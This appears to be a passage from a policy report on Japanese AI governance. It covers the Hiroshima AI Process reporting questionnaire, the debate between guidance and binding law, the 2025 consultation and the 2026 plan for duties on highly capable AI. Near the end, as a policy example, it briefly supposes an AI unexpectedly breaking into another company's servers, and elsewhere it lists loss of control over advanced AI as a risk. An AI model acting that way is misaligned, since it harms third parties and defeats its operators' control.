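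Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The G7 wrote that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches", which probably made it easier for governments with different plans for AI law to agree on one text. It also asked organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The code was therefore at least partly a stopgap, compatible with both binding law and Japan's preference for guidance.

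### The questionnaire in its first form

In the first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, organisations answered 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risk | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risk and securing information | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Public reporting on advanced systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
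| Internal governance and incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Marking AI content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Some of the 39 are really several questions. The one on security has five parts, covering cyber risk, the protection of weights, the handling of vulnerabilities, how often the organisation reviews its measures, and insider threats. Only one question, on whether an organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, had a yes-or-no answer. Organisations answered the rest in their own words and at any length, and could describe a single model or the whole company. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found. (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process.)

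Organisations could take part if they were in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that now works within the OECD), or another place that had signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This excluded companies in some countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, such as Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

The OECD publishes each report in full on its website. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, confirm that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear, with their logos,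 in a list called the HAIP Brand, but the OECD does not certify that they comply with the code.

The only penalty is removal from that list. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses its yearly report, ignores a request for more information, gives false answers or acts against what it reported. OECD staff do not verify the answers, so someone else, such as a journalist, a former employee or a regulator, would normally have to discover a false one.

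The answers to the first question show how much freedom organisations had. The OECD asked how each organisation would "define and/or classify different types of risks related to AI", and gave "unreasonable risks" as an example. Action 1 depends on that phrase, so the OECD was in effect asking organisations to supply the standard that the G7 had left out.

Asked how it classifies AI risks, the Japanese telecoms group NTT answers in two sentences in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It uses a common checklist across the group and sorts intended uses of AI into three levels of risk: unacceptable (which it prohibits), high, and limited. Later in the report, it adds that its definitions draw on the European Union's AI Act and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question by referring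 readers to a section of the company's website.

NTT's answer is easier to compare with other companies' answers, but it does not reveal which uses NTT prohibits. Anthropic's website may well contain more detail, but Anthropic can change its pages at any time, so a reader who follows the link a year later may not find the content Anthropic originally cited. Both answers satisfied the OECD's rules. A company can also satisfy them by admitting that it does not do what the code recommends. NTT, for example, wrote elsewhere in its report that it had not yet introduced a transparency report but planned to release one.

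### The 2026 redesign

Version 2.0 of the questionnaire came out on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The OECD (2026) had tested it with organisations from seven countries. The new version keeps the seven sections but changes some questions, and it is simpler in two main ways. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and then see how each one does it. Organisations also get different questions depending on whether they develop models, build applications on top of them or only deploy AI. For example, a hospital software firm that bought its model would not have to explain how the model was trained.

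The OECD also linked the form to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so that organisations can point to the tools they use, and added questions on AI agents. Of the first 31 organisations to use version 2.0, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*.

The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced AI, but the OECD now also wants reports from the much larger group of companies that build on or use such systems, particularly small and medium-sized ones. By launch day, more than 50 organisations had promised to report. They included OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as well as the fashion retailer Zalando, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Broader participation makes the reports more useful as a survey of how companies manage AI, but does less to reveal the risks of the most powerful models, which only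 a few of these organisations develop. Tick-boxes also reveal little about how thoroughly a company tests its models, since it could tick the box for red teaming whether it tested a model for an afternoon or for three months.

Organisations can submit a report at any time. At the launch, the OECD asked those wanting to be included in its next analytical review to submit by 1 September 2026. On 23 November, OECD staff wrote in *Inside AI risk management* that submissions for a forthcoming analytical report were due by 15 January 2027. The OECD seems to have extended the deadline, though the staff did not mention the earlier date.

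### How publishing could make AI safer

Japanese officials expect the questionnaire to work through disclosure rather than penalties. At a meeting summarised by the University of Tokyo (2026), an official from the communications ministry explained that the reports were a practical way to get companies to observe the code. Companies report on their own efforts, and users, markets and policymakers can then see information about safety. Bogen and her colleagues, who work mainly at two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe several ways this could change what companies do, and think the G7 and OECD need to explain the steps more clearly.

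The reporting process could have some effect before anyone reads a report. To answer the questions, a company has to consult its security, legal and research teams, and it may discover that they define an incident differently or that nobody is responsible for responding to one. This would help companies with immature controls most, but it depends on managers fixing the problems they find rather than just describing them vaguely in the report.

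Other developers might learn from the published reports. A start-up that has never run a red-teaming exercise can read how a larger company organises one and copy it. If enough companies do this, their terms and methods become more alike, and standards bodies can turn the common practice into a standard. This requires reports detailed enough to copy, but companies have reasons to withhold those details from competitors. Bogen and her colleagues found that most answers in the first round were general.

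Customers could apply pressure too. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might compare their reports and pick the one with better controls, giving the other a commercial reason to improve. Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, makes a similar argument on the OECD's blog in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026). Salesforce reports under the framework and sells AI to businesses, so it would gain if buyers rewarded transparency. Buyers would need to know that the reports exist and be able to compare the answers, but companies with weak controls have little reason to want comparable answers. In a survey by Bogen and colleagues, about half of the 110 respondents had some familiarity with the framework but no detailed knowledge of it. Ordinary buyers probably know less, since the researchers recruited respondents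 through AI mailing lists, LinkedIn and similar channels.

Even well-informed customers would care about some risks more than others. A bank has good reason to ask about privacy and security because it loses money if a model leaks its clients' data, but it loses little if a stranger uses the same model to design a weapon. Customer pressure is therefore likely to be weakest on the most serious dangers listed under Action 1, where most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

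Governments can use the reports that developers submit to the OECD to see which safety practices are common and workable, and then write them into standards, guidelines or laws. Bogen and her colleagues also suggest that governments count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI or award funding. This would fit Japan's agile governance and its use of procurement to encourage companies to follow guidance. But officials would see only what companies chose to disclose. The OECD can ask for non-public supporting information but cannot compel a company to provide it, and officials would get no information from developers that never submit a report.

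## The case for guidance over binding rules

Supporters of guidance accept that some companies will ignore it. The AI Policy Study Group, an expert committee under the Cabinet Office, acknowledged in its February 2025 interim report that soft law may leave the government dependent on what companies choose to do. The group still preferred soft law for most purposes. Less than four months later, parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which largely followed the group's proposals.

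### The interim report of February 2025

Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group. Its members included lawyers, a consumer adviser and staff from Fujitsu, NTT and NEC. They heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies, and the public consultation on their draft drew 4,557 comments. The group compared three tools:

- A law with penalties lets the authorities compel companies to act, but it can hold back the industry it regulates. Because it restricts people's rights, it must state clearly what it covers, and working that out takes time.
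- A law without penalties still has some effect, since companies in Japan and abroad take notice of a duty written into statute.
- Guidance can keep up with technology and foreign events and does less damage to innovation, but it may depend on goodwill.

The group therefore concluded that the state should respect companies' autonomy and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary effort to deal with the problem. It said officials should try existing laws first, and any new restriction should protect only rights that really need it, make clear what is allowed, and be manageable for a start-up.

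The group thought two things needed a statute immediately: a central body with clear authority to call on the ministries, and a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, for information about their practices and serious incidents. The first became the AI Strategic Headquarters and the second became, in substance, Article 16. The group also recommended a government guideline in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, and this became the guideline under Article 13.

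Medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services would stay with the ministries that already supervise them. If existing rules could not handle a new risk, the government should first clarify those rules and then consider changing them or adding new ones. The group left weapons development and cyberattacks to further work by the ministries concerned. It gave no test for deciding when voluntary effort had failed, which is a serious omission because the rule depends on that judgement.

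### Arguments that would apply in any country

Agile governance starts from the premise that law is slow and AI is fast, and the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team gave this as a reason for soft law in May 2024. Hiroki Habuka, a Kyoto University research professor, wrote several papers on agile governance while he was an official at the economy ministry. In an interview with a Washington think tank, CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), he said that regulations cannot keep pace with the diversity of social values either. (He also heads the AI Governance Association, whose members are nearly 100 companies.)

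Japan's older regulations offer some support for this argument. Many required a person to inspect something by eye or be present on site, even after cameras and software could do the job. The government began a campaign against these "analog regulations" in 2021 and had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 it targeted by May 2025, according to Habuka's later CSIS report, *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*. Technical thresholds can go out of date much faster. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The study group doubted that size was a good measure of risk, because strong smaller models were appearing. DeepSeek, a cheap and capable Chinese model, drew wide attention in January 2025, just after the group published its draft.

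These examples count against detailed rules, but a law can delegate the details. The AI Strategy Team described this option as "co-regulation", in which parliament sets the basic duties and a specialist body such as Japan AISI works out the specifics with industry. In June 2026, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council likewise called for rules about results rather than specifications, including new or stricter rules where the risk justified them. The study group's point about clarity still applies to co-regulation. A duty to "manage serious risks" will never go out of date, but it is hard to punish anyone fairly for breaking it. Duties to test a model and hand over the results are easier to enforce.

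A related argument is that developers understand their models better than officials do. Habuka cites the difficulty of assessing advanced models as one reason Japan had not regulated them. The AI Strategy Team feared that a regulator of such opaque technology could fall under the influence of the companies it supervises. Under soft law, companies tell the government about good practice and incidents, and the government uses this information to improve its guidance.

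Guidance only works if companies share bad news. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Habuka points out that a company that cooperates could face criticism for what it discloses, while one that refuses escapes scrutiny. He wants officials to use the information to learn rather than to criticise companies, and to limit who sees sensitive material. He also wants an open process for writing guidance, and faults the study group for its closed discussions. A penalty for refusing to answer would address the same problem more directly. Officials can demand a developer's test results without knowing how to build a safe model, so their lack of knowledge is, if anything, a reason to require disclosure. Companies could still have undue influence under soft law, because they help to write the guidelines.

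Supporters also argue that existing laws already cover most of the harm AI can do. Habuka holds that AI mostly amplifies familiar risks rather than creating new ones. The study group cited Japanese cases in which people had used AI to put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, to write a computer virus and to invent a woman in order to swindle victims. All three uses broke existing criminal law. The group also listed 14 example risks in a table and found relevant laws for all but one, the loss of control over an AI with human-level abilities across many tasks.

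Some of the 13 matches are weak. For a person who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and commits suicide, the table lists the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which mainly sets tasks for public bodies and would do little to make a developer change its chatbot. In the virus case, the Penal Code punishes the person who made the virus but does not require the AI developer to build in safeguards.

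Habuka explains that European authorities can act when a company skips a required process, whereas in Japan enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred. Japan still requires advance approval in some fields, such as medical devices. Waiting for harm is tolerable when a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan, since the bank can correct the decision and pay compensation, but it is much harder to defend for an attack that shuts down hospitals. The argument from existing law is therefore weaker for the catastrophic harms that people fear from the most capable models than for ordinary, reversible ones.

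The international argument is that voluntary standards let countries with different laws work together. The study group expected compatible rules to help Japanese companies sell abroad and to keep foreign AI services available in Japan. Habuka adds the political argument that countries have different values and that Japan aims to make their systems work together without exporting one set of values to everyone. Yoshinaga considers binding global rules unlikely and favours gradual convergence through shared principles.

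For this to work, the shared text must be specific enough that the steps a company takes to satisfy one government also count with another. Even then, this is a stronger case for voluntary agreements between countries than for voluntary rules within them. The EU, for example, took part in the Hiroshima AI Process and also has a binding law. Under that law, as Habuka notes, a company that follows recognised European standards is presumed to comply, so common standards and legal duties can coexist.

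### Arguments that depend on Japan

A country that rejects all the arguments above could still have reasons to choose soft law if its circumstances resembled Japan's. One is that Japan may have more to fear from using too little AI than from using too much, a point Keidanren has pressed for years. The summary of its *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023) treats whether to use AI as a settled question, though it also describes using AI and handling its risks as two sides of the same coin. In a 2025 request for regulatory reform, Keidanren argued that a country with a shrinking workforce needs new technology to cope, and that regulation must not hinder innovation.

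The study group's own evidence points partly against the argument's assumption that binding rules would discourage people from using AI. In an international survey the group cited, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. In another survey, the group found that people who were undecided about using generative AI, or did not want to use it, often said that privacy rules or ways to monitor and audit its use would make them more willing.

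Habuka agrees that worries about safety slow down Japanese companies, but he thinks they need clear guidance more than new law, partly because they dislike going to court and prefer to settle in advance what responsible conduct looks like. The AI Strategy Team noted that regulation might reassure users and increase use, or that its costs might put companies off. The surveys cannot show which is right, since people who want "regulation" may not care whether it is a statute or a well-publicised guideline.

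The other Japanese argument is that companies follow ministry guidance anyway, so penalties would add little. Yoshinaga explains why companies might comply. A company that ignores a guideline risks its reputation and its government support, and may provoke stricter rules later. Leading companies also often sit on the commissions that draft guidelines, which makes the guidelines awkward to ignore. *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, published by the International Bar Association, places the AI Promotion Act in an administrative tradition that often prefers guidance to punishment. Whether companies actually comply is considered later.

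Supporters also see Japanese companies' care about obeying the law as a reason to avoid binding rules. The study group thought a new regulation might make such careful companies hesitate more than necessary over research and new services. In the CSIS interview, Habuka agreed that people sometimes worry they are "too compliant". This argument is in some tension with the claim that companies treat guidance almost as law, because strict guidance ought then to frighten them too. Both claims can hold only if companies take guidance seriously enough to be safe but feel freer to experiment under it than under a statute. That is plausible where guidance shows a nervous manager how to go ahead, but less so where following it would mean giving up something profitable.

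The claim about compliance also depends partly on binding law. Yoshinaga argues that companies comply partly because they might otherwise face stricter regulation, but this motivates them only if they believe the government would legislate. She accepts that the model rests on trust and that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails.

Foreign developers are the hardest case for relying on guidance. The study group noted that distance can make it difficult to get their cooperation, so it wanted any rules to cover them explicitly. Yoshinaga thinks foreign companies that ignore guidelines could also face restrictions or closer oversight, though the current AI Promotion Act provides no basis for either.

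If soft law works in Japan because ministries and domestic companies have long relationships, other countries cannot get the same result by copying the guidelines. Habuka and Yoshinaga both present Japan as a possible model for others, so they need the general arguments for soft law. Those arguments mostly count against rigid rules and still allow simple duties to test and report.

### The ruling party's changing line

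The Liberal Democratic Party has promoted AI in its white papers, but it has been more open to binding law than its slogans suggest. In its April 2024 white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*, the party set out to make Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country", meaning the one where people understand AI best and can most easily develop and use it. The party wanted governance to be based on voluntary action by companies, but it also wanted the government to create a minimal legal framework for models with extremely large risks.

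The white paper included an outline of such a law, which a volunteer working group had drafted that February. The government would designate certain developers according to the scale and purpose of their models. These developers would have to:

- test the safety of AI in especially risky areas, using their own staff or outsiders
- share information about risks with the government and other companies
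- invest in security to protect unpublished model weights
- publish what their AI can and cannot do
- report regularly on how they were meeting these duties.

Industry would write the detailed standards, as in co-regulation. Officials could demand reports and inspect premises, and developers that broke their duties or disobeyed orders would face financial or criminal penalties. The AI Strategy Team's paper three months later was more tentative but also raised the possibility of a law for developers of high-risk models.

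The study group dropped these duties in 2025. Habuka gives several reasons: AI risks are complex and advanced models are hard to assess, President Trump had repealed the Biden administration's AI order, Europeans were worrying about their competitiveness, and the Liberal Democrats had lost their majority in October 2024. Only the first reason directly concerns whether soft law controls risk better. The rest explain why binding rules had become less attractive or harder to pass. Habuka sees the 2024 proposals as an exception to a policy that had changed little since 2016. At the meeting on the final report, Digital Minister Masaaki Taira called the "AI-friendly" stance unshakeable, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

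By May 2026 the party had changed its emphasis. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* argued that the problem was no longer a choice between strict and loose regulation, because AI agents now carry out tasks in the world and their mistakes could threaten lives, property and national security. The party proposed to "design" trust through rules, technical controls such as model evaluation and audits, and users' understanding of AI. It cited Anthropic's Mythos, which could find large numbers of unknown software flaws by itself, as a sign of how quickly the threat was growing.

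Much of this is compatible with soft law, which the party still wanted to use actively. But the party now applied agile governance to statutes as well, calling this "responsible agile governance". Japanese lawmakers usually look for "legislative facts", evidence of a problem that justifies a new law. The party said that waiting for such evidence had come to mean waiting for a serious accident, and that parliament should review and update the law before one happened.

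In 2026 the ruling party asked the Cabinet Office to consider measures, including penalties, against bad actors that defy requests under Article 16, so that the Japanese government would have no less information in an emergency than the United States, Europe or China. The party also wanted continued study of whether companies behind AI that society depends on should report on their safety arrangements. In 2024 officials had argued that the government should rely on guidance because AI changes faster than parliament can legislate. The ruling party agreed about the pace of change but concluded that parliament should start legislative work earlier.

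## The case for binding rules

Many people had asked for binding rules on AI well before the ruling party changed its emphasis. Most were concerned about existing harms, such as fake sexual images and false information. AI safety researchers who support binding rules instead worry that a failure of the most capable models could do irreparable damage.

### The consultation on the interim report

The public had four weeks, from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, to comment on the study group's draft report. The Cabinet Office counted 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 (about 93%) came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. It summarised the individuals' main views as four demands:

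- a law with penalties, because existing laws and guidelines were not enough
- a duty on developers of generative AI to disclose their training data, because many had used other people's work without permission
- rules on watermarks and similar marks, to prevent defamation and child sexual abuse images made with AI
- a place in the discussions for people whose work ends up in training data

Most organisations wanted the government to keep investigations and certification light, define its terms clearly and stay in line with other countries. The exceptions came mainly from the press and the creative industries. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association (2023) had already complained that the law lagged behind AI and that developers disclosed too little, and it now asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted compulsory labels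 on AI-generated content, and the Nippon Anime & Film Culture Association (NAFCA) wanted compulsory watermarks. NAFCA also complained that Japan was sacrificing its citizens' rights while other countries protected theirs.

Officials answered most comments with the same sentence, saying they had noted the opinion and expected it to inform future policy. They did add examples of what a government guideline might cover, such as steps to reduce inappropriate output, and mentioned duties to label AI content as one possible response to false information. The draft's table of risks and matching laws had listed no law for harmful interactions between people and AI, so at one person's suggestion they added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention.

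The study group met for half an hour on 4 February to consider the results. Staff told members that the revisions did not change the report's substance, according to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). One member said that the state's duty to protect lives and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation, but nobody objected to the text. The government may have decided against penalties earlier. On 20 January, while the consultation was still open, Jiji reported that the government would leave penalties out of the bill and publish the names of offending companies instead, according to *日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針* (2025). The Act as passed has no express power to name companies either.

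People chose whether to respond to the consultation, and those with a grievance had more reason to write, so the responses are not equivalent to a poll. Officials also counted comments by the part of the draft they addressed, not by the position they took, so the 975 individual comments on law and soft law include people on both sides. The 93% figure describes who wrote and does not measure how many wanted penalties.

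Surveys are better evidence of what the public thinks. In the 2023 survey, 77% of Japanese respondents favoured regulating AI, compared with 67% in the United States and 56% in China, according to the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill. The legal scholar Ogawa (2024) interviewed companies and surveyed citizens for *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, and found that both broadly accepted stricter rules for higher risks. This gives the commenters some support, but for a milder position than many of them took.

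Few of the demands for penalties got far in parliament. When a lower-house committee approved the bill in April 2025, the largest opposition party, the Constitutional Democrats, voted for it. Only the Communists and Reiwa voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). The Communist lawmaker Tetsuya Shiokawa argued for a ban on military AI, a separate issue from penalties for companies. The committee attached a nonbinding supplementary resolution asking the government to promote research on alignment (making AI act in line with human values and intentions) and to seek more effective measures against deepfake pornography.

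### Careless companies and the people they harm

A careful company tests its AI because it worries about its customers and reputation, and it would probably do much of what the guidelines recommend without them, while a careless company can ignore them. Guidance therefore tends to have the least effect on the companies that pose the most danger, and it can leave careful companies with costs that their rivals avoid. Penalties would give careless companies a reason to comply, provided that someone is likely to catch them.

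The AI Promotion Act gives people harmed by a careless company no enforceable rights, according to DDG's *Japan’s 2025 AI Promotion Act* (2025), a commentary by a French lawyer. They have to rely on general law because Japan has no specific rule on defective AI, according to Tanaka, Wachi and colleagues' *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024) explains that a developer's liability under the Civil Code may depend on what it could foresee and what it did to prevent harm. An outsider will struggle to prove either without the developer's records.

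One commenter on the draft report said that Japanese people seldom sue and that many victims would give up because of the cost. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), in *企業のAI導入・利用に必要な人権の視点*, identifies job applicants and consumers as people whose rights companies can violate by misusing AI. Both would struggle to bring a case, because each person's loss may be small and the company holds the evidence.

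The record companies wanted a duty to disclose who made a deepfake, because victims cannot sue someone they cannot identify. NAFCA wanted a new right against the use of people's voices in pornography or defamation, pointing out that existing publicity rights developed around celebrities and do little for anyone else. AiCAN, a company that makes AI systems, asked the study group to add people affected by AI to its three categories of main actors: developers, providers and users. Officials kept the three categories and replied that the report already mentioned other parties.

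Penalties and redress are separate remedies, although critics often ask for them together. A fine goes to the state and may deter the next offence. But a woman who loses a job because of a biased ranking tool needs an explanation, access to evidence and compensation, which a penalty clause does not provide.

### Foreign developers

Companies based abroad feel less of the social pressure that supports Japanese guidance. The study group had based part of its case for soft law on Japanese companies' respect for the law. JEITA, the electronics industry association, objected that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the habits of domestic firms were the wrong starting point. (It added that many foreign companies had higher ethical standards than Japanese ones.)

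SoftBank, Fujitsu, NAFCA and the national association of consumer advisers all wanted the same rules for everyone. SoftBank warned that some foreign companies would weigh the risk of penalties against their profits and move into grey areas, which could drive Japanese competitors out of business. The AI Promotion Act does not mention foreign companies, though discussions in parliament indicated that it covers them, according to Chambers. That coverage means little while there is no consequence for breaching the duty to cooperate. SoftBank's warning also counts against binding rules that carry only small fines, because a company that compares penalties with profits will treat them as a business expense.

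### Models that belong to no sector

Japan's sector laws mostly apply when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as diagnosis or lending. A general-purpose model belongs to no sector while its developer is training it, yet that is when the developer decides what to test, how well to protect the weights and whether to release the model. A developer that doesn't test whether its model can help with cyberattacks may not be breaking any sector law, and no ministry is clearly responsible for asking about it.

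NTT Data thought the law should require AI developers to give certain information to providers, the companies that build products on their models, because providers need it to explain their own services. It did not want a similar duty between providers and users, where the right information depends on the purpose. The proposal is fairly modest, but it came from a large technology company, so support for binding duties is not confined to people who distrust AI.

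### Harm that no revision can undo

Agile governance relies on learning from mistakes, which works when mistakes are small enough to survive and common enough to learn from, but works badly when the first serious failure could be an epidemic or an attack that cuts off a region's electricity. The study group knew of such dangers. The English draft of its report, published by the Cabinet Office, mentions the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to carry out cyberattacks.

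Safety researchers abroad have concluded that governments need powers to act before harm occurs. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. They wanted developers to have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, whereas Japan's current guidance lets developers judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Their argument applies to Japan even though the article was not about it, because a dangerous model could harm people there wherever its developer is based.

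This argument rarely came up in the 2025 consultation, which drew many comments on deepfakes and copyright but very few on whether voluntary testing is enough for the most capable models. Only 48 of the 4,217 comments from individuals, and seven of the 340 from organisations, addressed the part of the draft on threats to life, systemic risk and national security. The organisations listed by the Cabinet Office included neither the Japan Federation of Bar Associations nor any group working mainly on AI safety.

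### Where promotion reaches its limits

A 2026 review in the journal *Risk Sciences* reaches a similar concern by a different route. Its authors, Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, start from the problem that Japan was trying to solve, which they see as the cost of leaving AI unused. They accept the view that guidance can be a real constraint on companies in Japan. According to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, the journal publisher's summary, they identify three limits:

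- Promotion makes it cheaper to try AI but does not supply the money, technical staff or managerial authority that a small firm needs to replace old systems and reorganise its work.
- Voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare events with severe effects.
- Writing a preference for promotion into law may make it harder to introduce regulation when circumstances require it.

Binding duties would not fix the first limit, which calls for money and skilled people. The second and third limits support the case for hard law, though Wang and Yokoyama are less critical of the current system than many commenters were. They point out that the yearly revision of the AI Basic Plan lets the government change direction without amending the Act. A revision can change budgets and priorities, but Parliament would have to pass a law to require developers to test their models or to let officials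 demand the results.

Wang and Yokoyama also found that Japanese respondents scored among the highest in international tests of AI knowledge but were the least confident in their understanding. Their reluctance had more to do with trust than with rejecting AI. Enforceable rules might help if people distrust AI because nobody seems to be checking it, but they would help less if people mainly doubt their own judgement.

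### The replies

Opponents of hard law worry most about small companies. The start-up ikura told the government that heavy reporting duties could use up a young company's resources and slow its work. JEITA feared that rules could be too expensive for all but large firms, keeping new competitors out. JANE opposed penalties because they might discourage research, but it accepted that some duties could make the system effective. These are good reasons not to impose the same duties on every company that uses AI. They are much weaker reasons to oppose duties limited to the few developers of the most capable models, whose training costs are likely to be far higher than the cost of a safety report.

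Badly written rules could also hinder safety research. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a public research body, explained that its researchers sometimes have to deliberately build harmful AI or attack existing models to find their weaknesses. A law could exempt this work, but the drafters would have to define it in a way that keeps others from misusing the exemption.

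Enforcement is a harder problem. If officials can fine a company in Osaka but not one overseas, the law will burden domestic firms and leave their foreign rivals alone. The government has some power over large foreign developers with customers, staff or assets in Japan, but almost none over a developer that sells nothing there and posts its model online for anyone to download. This limits what hard law can achieve, but it isn't a reason to prefer soft law, because guidance has the same weakness.

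Several companies thought technology would overtake any rule. Salesforce expected the EU's computing threshold to change, and Amazon and Microsoft said auditors still lacked mature standards for checking AI. SoftBank worried about rules that apply to models already in training, since a developer might have to start again after months of work. Lawmakers can deal with much of this by setting transition periods and letting officials update the technical details.

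The companies' advice on incident reports is more troubling. Microsoft wanted any reporting duty to cover only confirmed incidents, not near misses. That would save work, and Bengo4.com, an online legal services company, warned that strict reporting duties under privacy law had sometimes delayed companies in helping their customers. But near misses are some of the best evidence officials could get about a disaster that has never happened.

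### Different harms, different remedies

Different objections to soft law support different binding rules. Most of those raised in the consultation concern everyday harms, which come from many kinds of AI and often from old or cheap systems. The argument about irreversible harm applies to a small number of very capable models.

| Objection | Harm it concerns | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and false information | Everyday | Labels, fast removal, action against the person responsible |
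| Unfair decisions about jobs or loans | Everyday | Explanations, access to evidence, compensation |
| Foreign companies ignoring guidance | Both | The same duties for all, with penalties large enough to matter |
| Developers skipping tests or protecting weights badly | Mainly catastrophic | Testing, security and reporting duties before release |

A law that covers only the most capable models would not help a woman whose former partner made a fake image of her with an older model that anyone can download. Making it easier to sue would help her, but lawsuits are a poor defence against an attack that shuts down hospitals across a region, because the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

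## The 2026 plan for legal duties on the most capable AI

The Japanese government now stands between these two camps. It wants to keep relying on guidance for most AI but impose legal duties on a few very capable services, whose first serious failure could do damage on the scale of that hospital attack. Its 2026 amendment plan outlines a bill that would add duties, orders and penalties to the AI Promotion Act.

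### From first meeting to bill outline

On 22 October 2026, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI strategy, to review the Act and related laws and to strengthen Japan AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The Cabinet Office gave the legal work to a group of seven, chaired by Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. The other members are two professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren. The group's task was to consider how the law should address highly capable AI that could endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

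At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that simply debating whether to regulate more or less was no longer enough. The minutes do not name speakers, but 日本時事新聞 summarised their views. One member thought the voluntary collection of information under Article 16 worked in some places but not others, so some disclosure might now need hard law. Another pointed out that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, and asked whether officials should be able to demand reports when harm is only likely. A third view was that sector laws cover AI close to the point of use but not the development and testing of models.

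On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi told a French-hosted conference on AI security that Japan would review the Act. On 11 November, officials gave the group a first draft, and members heard from six companies. On 18 November, the officials circulated a fuller outline without calling a meeting. The government presented the outline of the bill on 27 November, 30 days after the group first met.

### One box out of four

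The draft of 11 November sorted AI by capability and type of harm into four categories. Officials saw a strong need for hard law in only one of them.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain capability | Hard law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The specified risks are those that have become more prominent since parliament passed the Act, including the use of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious social disorder. Deepfakes and unfair loan rejections by a powerful model therefore remain under existing law. Most of the people who asked for penalties in the 2025 consultation would get nothing new from the plan.

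Officials also separated companies that provide AI services from the people and organisations that use them. They thought criminal law and sector laws could handle much of what users do, but no existing law covered providers properly. A company that builds someone else's model into its product falls in between. The working group thought the original provider should take the safety measures and advised caution about putting the same duties on everyone downstream. It may also exempt services that pose little risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

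The scheme spares almost all start-ups, because very few offer a model that could play a central part in a catastrophe. But it assumes that only the strongest models will have dangerous abilities, and cheaper models tend to catch up. If the government keeps the capability threshold fixed, the law will cover more companies each year. If the government keeps raising it, the law will stop covering models that were considered dangerous enough to regulate a year or two earlier.

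### The duties and powers

The outline of 18 November lists what the law should contain, according to 日本時事新聞:

- **Safety measures.** Providers would have to protect against the specified risks. The news agency Kyodo gave two examples, in a report relayed by the Chinese site IT之家. An AI should refuse to explain how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the provider should prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers.
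- **Reports of serious harm.** Providers would have to tell the government when serious harm occurs.
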